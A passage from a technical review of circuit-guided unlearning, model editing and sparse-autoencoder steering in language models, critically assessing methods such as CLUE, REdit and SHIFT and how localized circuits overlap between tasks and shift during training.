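Of the other baselines, MEMIT and the gradient-based method PCGU retained less than DEPN, and gradient ascent and NPO on all the weights retained less than PO. CLUE caused the most forgetting in ten of the 12 pairs of forget and retain sets, and had the best score on the retained task and on other tasks in all 12.

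CLUE's lead in forgetting is only two to three points, and its lead on the retained task is less impressive than it looks because the retain loss trained it on that very task, often raising its score above the original model's. With Winogrande as the retain set, accuracy on Winogrande rose from 72.9% to 99.2% after unlearning WMDP Cyber. But the same model scored only 61.0% on Winogrande in the standard software the researchers used for the general tests. The model seems to have learned the format of the retain set more than it preserved the skill.

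The scores on other tasks are a better guide to collateral damage, and they fell by 15 to 22 points on average even with CLUE. CLUE also changed more than half of the weights (55% to 58%), compared with 74% to 79% for DEPN and 90% for WAGLE. Chen and colleagues did not compare CLUE with a random selection of the same size. The comparison matters because random selection outperformed WAGLE in most of Lee and colleagues' tests.

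As the researchers combined more retain tasks, up to ten drawn at random from a list of 12, forgetting fell and general ability rose. They attribute this to a larger conflict group, which is plausible because each added retain circuit can include more of the components that the forget circuit uses.

### Forgetting as the circuits become denser

Chen and colleagues varied how much the circuits left out by lowering their sparsity from 0.95 to 0.2, with SST-2 as the retain set. Sparsity here must mean the share of connections left out, although one sentence in the paper defines it the other way round. The circuits therefore ranged from keeping 5% of the connections to keeping 80%.

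As sparsity fell, the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's shrank, and forgetting improved on all three unlearning tasks. This could be because sparse circuits omit OR branches that keep the unwanted behavior going. But a denser forget circuit also makes more weights available for training, which could itself make forgetting easier.

Another experiment by the group supports the second explanation. The researchers let each method change between 10% and 90% of the weights, and forgetting improved as the share grew, for the baselines as well as for CLUE. CLUE produced more forgetting than the other localization methods at every share, so the choice of weights may matter too. But CLUE also trains in two stages with different losses, which could account for its lead.

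Changing more weights does not always help, though. PO changed every weight but caused less forgetting than CLUE, which changed little more than half. That comparison doesn't cover the sparse end of the range, where a circuit with 5% of the connections may leave training too few weights to change.

The link between faithfulness and forgetting is weak evidence for similar reasons. Both improve with density, so they would rise together even if neither affected the other. In theory, a circuit can be faithful without being enough for forgetting, since faithfulness needs only one branch of an OR and removal needs all of them. A more informative test would compare unlearning with removal-only circuits to unlearning with two-way circuits of the same size. Chen and colleagues had both kinds in their earlier study but only ablated them.

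The experiment also doesn't show how the extra forgetting affected retained accuracy, because the researchers did not report that accuracy at each density. In their conference slides on *CLUE*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues report the best unlearning performance at a sparsity of about 0.7, where the circuits keep 30% of the connections. Since forgetting kept improving in denser circuits, something else must have become worse beyond that point, probably retained ability, but the slides give no figures. In the experiment that varied the share of weights, retained ability rose and fell without a steady trend.

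Compressing a model may also undo a dense intervention. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, a process called 4-bit quantization. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes how an unlearning method's changes become less likely to survive this rounding as they are spread over more weights. For example, changes with a total size of 1 (the square root of the sum of their squares) move each weight by 0.1 when spread evenly over 100 weights, but by only 0.01 when spread over 10,000. If the levels are 0.05 apart, rounding will usually undo the smaller changes. The paper's method therefore restricts training to a minimal circuit of MLP components. This circuit must be chosen correctly because, according to the paper, concentrating the changes in arbitrary weights damages retained performance.

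How much a model forgets also depends on the knowledge being removed. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit for each forget-set example with reference circuits for examples that were easy or hard to unlearn, and used the comparisons to select an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU. With the same unlearning methods and settings, forgetting was 14.1 points lower on the hard set than on the default one, and 3.3 points higher on the easy set. The hard examples relied on longer paths through later layers. The best circuit density may therefore differ from one body of knowledge to another.

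### Training the shared components

With WMDP Cyber as the forget set and SST-2 as the retain set, the forget group contained 3.7% of the model's components and the conflict group 44.2%. This much overlap is surprising for tasks as different as answering questions about cyberattacks and classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. Both circuits may include components for general language processing, spurious components, or both.

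Chen and colleagues changed parts of the procedure for this pair of datasets. The table shows the effects in percentage points, relative to CLUE's scores of 73.3% for forgetting, 91.0% for the retained task and 38.8% for other tasks. In the last three rows, gradient ascent replaces PO as the forget loss.

| Change to CLUE | Forgetting | Retained task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the forget group | −4.5 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
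| Train all weights in the second stage | −0.5 | −26.4 | −5.3 |
| Train the conflict group first and the forget group last | −2.4 | −19.2 | −1.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget group | −1.2 | −6.7 | −0.3 |
| Gradient ascent on the conflict group | −0.5 | −19.1 | −1.2 |
| Gradient ascent on both groups | −2.1 | −52.9 | −2.6 |

Of the study's results, the first two rows come closest to separating the effects of omitting components from those of including extra ones. Skipping the forget group omits components that CLUE had identified as targets. This reduced CLUE's 28.8 points of forgetting by about a sixth and hardly affected anything else. Training all the weights includes every component that CLUE had left out of the conflict group. This did not improve forgetting, but it lowered accuracy on the retained task to 64.6%, below the original model's 72.7%.

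In this case, omission weakened the removal and inclusion damaged other abilities, as the definitions would suggest. But the sizes of the two losses can't be compared, because the omission involved less than 4% of the components and the inclusion involved more than half.

None of these tests trained the conflict group on the forget loss alone, which would treat the shared components purely as targets. Gradient ascent on the conflict group comes closest, but it still included the retain loss. It lowered the score on the retained task by 19.1 points, compared with 6.7 for gradient ascent on the forget group. Part of that difference is probably because the conflict group is about 12 times as large and was trained for five times as long.

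When the order of training was reversed, so that the forget group came last, accuracy on the retained task fell by 19.2 points. This casts some doubt on the groups themselves, because the forget group should have no important role in that task. One explanation is that the retain circuit omitted some shared components, which then ended up in the forget group. In the normal order, the second stage could repair the damage from training them. The retained task may also have come to depend on these components while the conflict group was training.

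When the researchers repeated the localization after unlearning, the conflict group had shrunk from 44.2% to 28.0% of components and the forget group had grown from 3.7% to 8.6%. They see this as a sign that training separated the two circuits. The change also means that the original localization was out of date by the end of training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, question whether circuits found before training can reliably guide it.

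*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) made language models that recommend movies and books forget some of their users' ratings. It also sorts components into three groups, but it trains the forget-specific group only to forget and the retain-specific group only to retain. For the shared group, it computes one gradient for forgetting and one for retaining. When the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds them with weights that sum to 1.

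Under these rules, the weights affect only the shared group. On book ratings, lowering the weight on retention from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced Llama 2's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a book the user liked above one the user didn't, from 75.3% to 71.3%. Forgetting, measured by how closely the model's predictions matched those of a model retrained without the deleted ratings, did not improve. In GPT-2, the same change lowered AUC from 72.9% to 69.1% and improved forgetting slightly, as divergence from the retrained model fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The team did not try a weight of zero, which would have treated the shared components purely as targets, so the full drop in AUC could well be larger than the roughly four points measured here.

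## Updating circuits that other tasks share or that training moves

CLUE's forget and retain circuits shared many components, and the groups of components had changed by the end of unlearning. A circuit that is accurate for one task at one moment can still misdirect an update if other tasks depend on the same components or if training moves the task to different ones.

### How much circuits overlap between tasks

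Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits for six tasks in five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit is the set of units in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They built circuits once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

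They then measured three things:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random set of units minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus its average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated.

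The table gives the median for reuse and the average for the other two. RelP is similar to EAP-IG but replaces ordinary gradients with a modified signal.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

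Circuits of heads and MLP layers were stable across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage to a task as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task but varied greatly between examples. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar patterns.

The overlap between the larger units is partly arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is about 24 units. With EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP layers on every task. Circuits that contain nearly every MLP layer are bound to overlap, and ablating that many layers would probably ruin performance on any task. Such circuits also leave too few MLP layers outside them for a fair random comparison. With RelP, which selected more heads, the specificity gap in the two Gemma models was about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap was close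 to zero even with RelP, but most of those circuits also had little effect on their own task.

Removing the shared units usually did not leave a circuit specific to one task. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts and ablated them separately. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition, and ablating an exclusive part usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. Ablating addition's exclusive part, however, removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

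All of this concerns ablating whole units, a much cruder change than most edits. The side effects of a ROME edit, for example, depend on how much the keys overlap within one layer, so sharing a layer makes collateral damage possible but does not determine its extent.

Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness of omitting too much, since the list covers only about 4% of what a typical example relies on. Ablating the neurons common to indirect-object prompts left accuracy on the task unchanged. A test with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The second ablation also removed several times as many features, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it is plausible, as Li and Subramani suggest,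 that the shared features represent the sentence template and the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

### Circuit distance and interference

If shared circuits cause collateral damage, edits should spill over more between tasks whose circuits are more alike. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, tested this with patterns of logical reasoning, such as inferring "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C". Each pattern appears in questions about many subjects. They aimed to correct how a model handles one pattern without changing its answers on the others.

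For each pattern, the researchers used EAP to score the connections in Qwen2.5-3B, averaged the scores over ten questions, and kept the top 5% of connections. If w₁ and w₂ are the scores of a connection in two circuits, the distance between the circuits is

1 − (sum of min(w₁, w₂)) / (sum of max(w₁, w₂)),

where both sums run over all connections in either circuit. Suppose three connections have scores of 3, 1 and 0 in one circuit and 2, 0 and 2 in the other. The smaller values add up to 2 and the larger ones to 6, so the distance is 0.67.

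A second measure, edit distance, divides the sum of |w₁ − w₂| by the same denominator. In the example this is 4/6, or 0.67 again. The two formulas always agree, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The third measure, optimal transport distance, instead calculates how far the weight in one circuit must move to match the other, counting moves between similar connections as shorter.

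Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a few questions with pattern i and measured the interference with pattern j:

interference = |accuracy on j after the edit − accuracy on j before it|.

Greater distance between circuits was associated with less interference. The correlation stayed negative when the researchers changed the size of the edit, the random seed and the sample of questions. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to overlap. The consistent sign supports the direction of the relationship, but not proportionality. Interference is measured as an absolute value, so it also includes improvements. If accuracy on j starts at 60%, a rise to 70% and a fall to 50% both score 10 points, so overlap might predict helpful transfer as well as damage.

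### Reshaping circuits before an edit

Lei and colleagues then changed the distances. Their method, REdit, trains the model before the edit so that questions with the same pattern produce similar connection scores and questions with different patterns produce dissimilar ones. One of its two protections penalizes changes to predictions on questions the model already answers correctly. The other, null-space protection, weakens the part of each update that would affect the model's performance on the pattern being reshaped. REdit then makes the edit by ordinary fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter.

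The table shows results for three levels of difficulty. Generality is accuracy on other questions with the edited pattern, and locality is the share of correct answers on other patterns that stay correct after the edit. The last two columns show REdit's locality without one of its protections.

| Level | Generality, LoRA alone | Generality, REdit | Locality, LoRA alone | Locality, REdit | Without null-space protection | Without prediction penalty |
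|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 84.9% | 94.3% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 64.8% | 91.5% | 94.3% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

Spillover fell from about 15% to 6% of previously correct answers at the easiest level, and by two to three percentage points at the harder ones. Circuits for different patterns moved further apart and interfered less with each other. Reshaping on only some patterns still helped with the rest. In a smaller model, Gemma-3 1B, locality rose from 76.3% to 80.6% at the easiest level but only from 87.0% to 87.3% at the hardest.

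These results are stronger evidence than the original correlation, because the researchers changed the circuits and then observed less spillover. But they don't isolate the effect of distance. At level 3, removing either protection eliminated most of the gain in locality over LoRA alone, and no test kept both protections without the reshaping. Some of the improvement in generality also came before the edit, since reshaping alone slightly raised the model's accuracy, most noticeably at level 1.

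### Whether sharing causes the spillover

Circuit overlap and spillover could be correlated because both depend on how similar two tasks are. Similar tasks tend to use similar components, and training on one may also affect the other for reasons unrelated to which components they share. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that a model's learning of a concept was 18.5 points worse when it trained at the same time on closely related concepts than when it trained on the least related ones. About 60% of that gap came from similarity in meaning rather than from shared words. A correlation between circuit overlap and spillover might therefore reflect similarity in meaning, unless the experiment controls for it.

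Protecting the shared components is a more direct test. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one task and measured the damage to a very different one, such as translation after sentiment classification. Across 24 pairs of tasks, performance on the second task tended to fall more when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance. This supports a causal role for sharing, but freezing any components limits how much a model can change, which could also explain the recovery. Freezing an equal number of unshared components would separate the two explanations.

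*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) varies how much circuits share by training transformers on two copying tasks under different schedules. Balanced training usually led both tasks to rely on the same part of an attention layer, while imbalanced training led one task to rely more on attention and the other on an MLP layer. The researchers then trained each model to refuse one of the tasks. How far refusal spread to the other task was related to how specialized the circuits were, including in the rare cases where balanced training had produced separate circuits. Those cases make it less likely that the schedule itself, rather than the separation, explains the result.

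When two tasks share components, changing one task's circuit can also harm the other task without the reverse being true. In *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026), amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 lowered the fluency of generated poetry by 8 to 12 points, but amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The change in layer 8 affects everything computed afterwards, while a change in layer 21 comes too late to affect the arithmetic in layer 8. A single overlap score cannot show this asymmetry. Jaccard overlap, for example, is the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined, so it is the same in both directions.

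Checking only which weights an update changes does not help much either. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) points out that training on two subjects can change almost entirely different weights and still cause interference, because both subjects use the same neurons when the model runs. Of the subjects it tested, mathematics and question answering had the most similar sets of highly active neurons (Jaccard overlap 0.515), and later training on question answering damaged mathematics more than later training on any other subject did.

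Together, these experiments make it likely that sharing causes some of the spillover, but how much is unclear. An engineer could not predict from an overlap score alone which task will get worse.

### How circuits move during fine-tuning

Even a circuit that no other task shares may be out of date by the end of training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues tracked circuits through fine-tuning, using 15 datasets and two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They usually trained each model on a target task together with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because they wanted to preserve performance on it. Each circuit component was a single weight matrix in an attention head or MLP layer.

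They defined three measures. Circuit distance here differs from Lei and colleagues' measure, because it compares the same task before and after training. If I(e) is the effect of ablating connection e, then

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |I_after(e) − I_before(e)|.

Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between circuits found from two random samples, each containing a fifth of the task's data. Circuit conflict is the number of clauses in the smallest set that prevents the circuits for both tasks from working at once. It uses the same logical clauses as CLUE.

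The table gives results for Mistral-7B. Induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, Reverse means reversing a list, and FEVER and zsRE test factual knowledge. Gender means choosing the right pronoun, tested only on examples the model already answered correctly. The distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
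|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Gender, already mastered | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Circuits shifted even when the model had nothing left to learn about the target examples. The shifts were larger in attention than in MLPs for every task in the table except Gender, and larger for skills than for factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that MLPs shift less because they have far more parameters, so the knowledge in them is more entrenched.

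Some of the apparent movement may be measurement noise. The stability scores show that two samples from the same task can produce noticeably different attention circuits at a single point in training. Because attention circuits are the less stable kind, noise could account for part of their greater distance. The distance between two circuits found from different samples at the same point in training would be a useful baseline.

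The same caution applies to single neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared 200-neuron circuits in base models with those in versions trained to follow instructions. Only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons were the same, although the circuits stayed concentrated in the same layers. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary greatly between examples of one task, so training may not account for all of the difference.

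Sharing components with other tasks may make a circuit move during training. When Chen and colleagues trained on Gender while trying to preserve other tasks, the attention distance rose from 1.44 to 1.67 as the share of conflicting components grew from 5.9% to 15.6%. The number of preserved tasks also grew, from two to five, which could explain part of the rise. But between the two combinations with five tasks, attention still moved more in the one with more conflict (1.67 against 1.56).

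### Components that freezing locks

Many targeted methods find a circuit and then freeze everything outside it. Suppose component D of the invented model now contributes only 0.5, but unrestricted training would make it responsible for most of the behavior. Leaving D out of the circuit is reasonable today, but freezing everything except A and B prevents D from taking on that role. Relative to the model that unrestricted training would produce, the circuit has an omission error. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality can't detect this error because they depend only on the current weights.

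Chen and colleagues looked for this harm by training Mistral-7B in three ways: updating the whole model, updating only the 800 components in the initial circuit, and updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both restricted versions did better than full training, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random selection. Circuits also moved further under restricted training than full training. The researchers conclude that the initial circuit contains only some of the components needed for training, and that freezing the others obstructs learning.

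The tie with random selection shows that the initial circuit was a poor guide to which components to train, but it doesn't show that locking the others did much harm. Any harm was smaller than the benefit of training fewer weights. If important omissions were holding training back, a larger circuit should also help, and it hardly did. On arithmetic, target accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% as the circuit grew from 500 to 4,000 components, and random selections scored between 72% and 75%. Chen and colleagues put the best size at 3,000 to 3,500 components, which is nearly 80% of the model's total, so training at that size was barely localized. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 24% to 27% throughout, about chance for four-option questions, so this test can't show which selection better preserved the other task.

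The best evidence for the locking explanation comes from what the researchers call future localization. They trained the model without restrictions, found the circuit in the trained model, and used that circuit to choose what to update in the original model. On arithmetic, this gave clearly better accuracy on both tasks than using the initial circuit. However, the future circuit adds components the model came to use during training and drops ones it stopped using, so it corrects omissions and inclusions together. Future localization also requires a full training run before the targeted one, so it works better as a test of the idea than as a practical method. Revising the editable weights partway through training, as Qian and colleagues' late check allows, would avoid that requirement.

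An option that takes less compute is to predict how the circuit will change. Chen and colleagues noticed that circuits found with gradient-based methods moved less during training, and they think gradients may partly predict the final circuit. On arithmetic, the circuit moved a distance of 1.27 with EAP and 1.55 with Edge Pruning. Target accuracy was 73% with EAP and 74% with Edge Pruning, so less movement did not improve accuracy there.

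### Why localization seems to work for knowledge

Studies of unlearning and fact editing often report that localization beats random selection. Chen and colleagues call this an illusion of effectiveness. They argue that these studies mostly target factual knowledge, which relies on MLPs, and that MLP circuits change relatively little during training. The circuit found before training therefore still resembles the one afterwards, and localization appears to guide training well, but the same method would fail for a skill that depends on attention.

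They tested this by unlearning the biological knowledge in WMDP and, separately, the Induction skill. They again measured forgetting as the share of wrong answers, and they measured retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Components trained | Forgetting, WMDP Bio | Retention, WMDP Bio | Forgetting, Induction | Retention, Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
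| Initial circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit outperformed random selection by more on knowledge than on Induction, as the explanation predicts. But its lead on knowledge was only 2.0 points for forgetting and 1.6 for retention, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 on Induction. Forgetting on Induction was already above 95% with random components, so the circuit had little room to do better. The two tasks also differ in more ways than their reliance on MLPs, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

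The advantage this account tries to explain is also smaller than it assumes. Lee and colleagues studied factual knowledge in MLP vectors, where circuits should move little, yet even training the correct vectors gave no detectable benefit right after unlearning. Localization may help only when the circuit stays in place, but in their experiments that was not enough.

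## Steering and unlearning with sparse autoencoder features

Steering does not change the model's weights, so it avoids the problem of circuits that move during training. People who steer with SAEs can make both kinds of error when they choose a few features from a large dictionary. The SAE's reconstruction error is another source of omission.

### Changing one feature

An SAE writes an activation vector x as

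x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε,

where each v is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current token (usually zero), b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, and the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in its activations.

Ablating a feature sets its strength to zero, clamping sets it to a chosen value, and amplifying adds to it. If the new strength is α and the error stays in place, the model continues with

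x′ = x + (α − f)v.

Suppose x is (6, 4). The SAE finds a gender feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 5, and a profession feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 4. With b at zero, the reconstruction is (5, 4) and the error is (1, 0). Ablating the gender feature gives (1, 4), because the error still contains a sixth of the gender signal. Clamping the feature to 10 gives (11, 4).

Some researchers discard the error and pass on only the edited reconstruction. In the example, this would change (6, 4) to (5, 4) before any feature is edited.

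### Where omissions and inclusions arise

An omission can occur because the dictionary has no feature for a concept, so the concept's signal stays in the reconstruction error or is mixed into features for other things. It can also occur because the dictionary splits the concept across several features and the explanation includes only some of them.

Inclusion errors come mostly from labels. People or language models usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it, and they can misidentify the concept. Even a correctly labeled feature may detect its concept without affecting the output. Choosing a mislabeled feature for steering often means both including the wrong feature and leaving out the right one.

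A feature can also look spurious because researchers steered it in the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which the matching feature pointed opposite to the true concept. Steering it in the supposedly positive direction had a measured effect of exactly zero, because the model's output stage cuts off negative values.

### SHIFT, a profession classifier that relied on gender

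Marks and colleagues tested a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers then tried to remove its reliance on gender without any data that separated gender from profession.

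1. They found the circuit behind the classifier's answers, which contained 67 features.
2. They inspected each feature, reading the texts that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the original, confounded data.

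The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the classifier's accuracy when scored against gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
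| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen by their effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen by their effect on gender accuracy | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The two errors have partly different effects here. If the list of 55 had omitted important gender features, the classifier would still have followed gender, but it hardly did. Retraining is a tougher test because gender predicted every label in the retraining data. Retraining would therefore have reinforced any usable trace of gender, but the gender score fell slightly. This suggests that the omissions, including whatever gender signal remained in the reconstruction error, did little harm.

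Wrongly removing features that matter for profession would lower the profession score even after the classifier stopped relying on gender. SHIFT alone scored 4.5 points below the classifier trained on balanced data, and retraining closed the gap. The removed features may have included some useful ones that others could replace, or the old classifier may only have needed adjusting to its changed inputs.

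### Removing features without human judgment

For the fourth row of the table, Marks and colleagues replaced their judgment with a ranking that used the gender labels of the balanced test data. The ranking matched SHIFT on profession and gender but was 13 points lower on the worst group. Both methods selected 55 features from the same 67, so at most 12 features on either list were missing from the other. Choosing a few different features can evidently change the result for one group a lot while barely changing the average.

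The large overlap also makes the value of human judgment hard to measure. Two random lists of 55 features would share about 45 on average, so a random list would be a useful control.

Neurons did much worse. The researchers abandoned the version that relied on human judgment because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. Even when they used the gender labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, the classifier still followed gender 73% of the time, a clear sign of omission. This may be partly because a neuron accounts for less of a behavior than a feature does. In the same paper's tests of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

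*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT, either with a language model judging the features or with no judge. The test is much faster without a judge, but it doesn't check whether the removed features are interpretable.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) changes the dictionary instead. It reruns SHIFT with specialized SAEs, trained to capture rare concepts, and chooses the features automatically. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with a specialized SAE and 76.0% with a general one, which suggests that the general dictionary lacks some needed features. However, the general SAE's scores are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgment, so the two SAEs' features may also have been chosen differently. After retraining, the gap shrank to half a point (89.5% against 89.0%). Cutting the dictionaries to an eighth of their width apparently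 hurt the general SAE more, lowering its worst-group accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 78.8% for the specialized one.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

SHIFT started from features that already affected the classifier. Steering often starts from a feature's label instead, so it is more likely to pick a feature that detects the labeled concept but doesn't affect the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed two scores to distinguish such features from those that do affect the output.

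Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, found in the same way that Hong and colleagues read concept vectors. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are among these 20. The output score comes from amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looking at the highest-ranked of the 20:

output score = P(after) − P(before), with P = (1 − r/V) p.

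Here p is that token's probability, r is its rank, and V is the vocabulary size. Since r is usually much smaller than V, the score is close to the gain in probability.

In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in layer 8 that detects the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Across the 2B and 9B models, high input scores usually appeared in early layers and high output scores in late layers, and few features had both.

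When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the steered text contained about twice as many of the 20 tokens. Discarding features at random had no such effect. The test is somewhat circular, though, because the score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench is more independent. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2. It had found that SAEs performed worse than simple alternatives. The table shows its results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

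| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the figures AxBench reported. Filtering multiplied the score from their own rerun by 1.9 in layer 20 and by only 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts assigned to low-scoring features, whereas the other methods were tested on every concept. It therefore reduces inclusion errors partly by introducing omissions, and the average score excludes the concepts that can no longer be steered.

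### Labeling errors as an explanation for poor steering

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, attribute the weak results of SAEs to problems with feature labels. They compared several ways of making four models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, in response to open-ended prompts. SAEs needed larger changes to the activations than the logit lens, which treats each word in the vocabulary as a feature. Prompting kept the text more coherent than any of the interventions did.

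Their example is a feature labeled "references to coffee" that sometimes represents beans and coffee beans, so it only sometimes produces the word "coffee". They chose topics for which the dictionaries had labeled features, so a complete lack of candidate features can't explain the result. But they didn't correct the labels and try again. Their method also discarded the reconstruction error, and they counted success by whether the chosen word appeared, which favors a method whose features are words. The labels are therefore a plausible but unproven cause in this study.

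Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, come closer to testing it. They took posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and looked for features whose activity predicted the tags users had given the posts. They then relabeled each of the best-matching features with its tag. In Gemma 2 9B, these features steered about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, but not as well as prompting. Randomly chosen features with their old labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

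Some of the improvement came from choosing better features, since the selected features beat random ones even when both kept their old labels. Some may have come from the new labels describing easier concepts, because prompting also improved with them. But the new labels also nearly closed the gap between features and prompting in how well the text incorporated the concept. Easier concepts alone would not obviously close that gap, so mislabeling probably accounts for a good part of the earlier failure.

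Jørgensen and Hansen also required a minimum output score, but removing this requirement made the results only slightly worse. This fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' view that activations hardly help in finding features for steering. Perhaps a feature that tracks a popular topic across whole posts is more likely to influence the output than one that responds to a particular word.

Activation-based scores can still badly misrepresent the effect of steering a feature. In four sets of tests, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients used to select features with the effects of steering them. The typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. Its sign was wrong for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, so relying on it would often have pushed the answer the wrong way.

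A low steering score doesn't identify the error by itself, because it can result from a wrong label, a feature that detects a concept without promoting it in the output, a missing concept, or a badly chosen steering strength. Intervening on the feature and observing what text it promotes can expose a wrong label. Finding a better feature elsewhere in the dictionary proves that one was overlooked, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it. Even a successful test may not establish what a feature does in every context, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across the contexts that activate it.

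### Stopping when the reconstruction is poor

Reconstruction error offers a more direct warning of omissions, because anyone can measure it without knowing which concept is missing. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used it to decide when to steer CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Their method, VS2, amplifies every feature that is active on an image. If α is the overall strength, the image's activation x becomes

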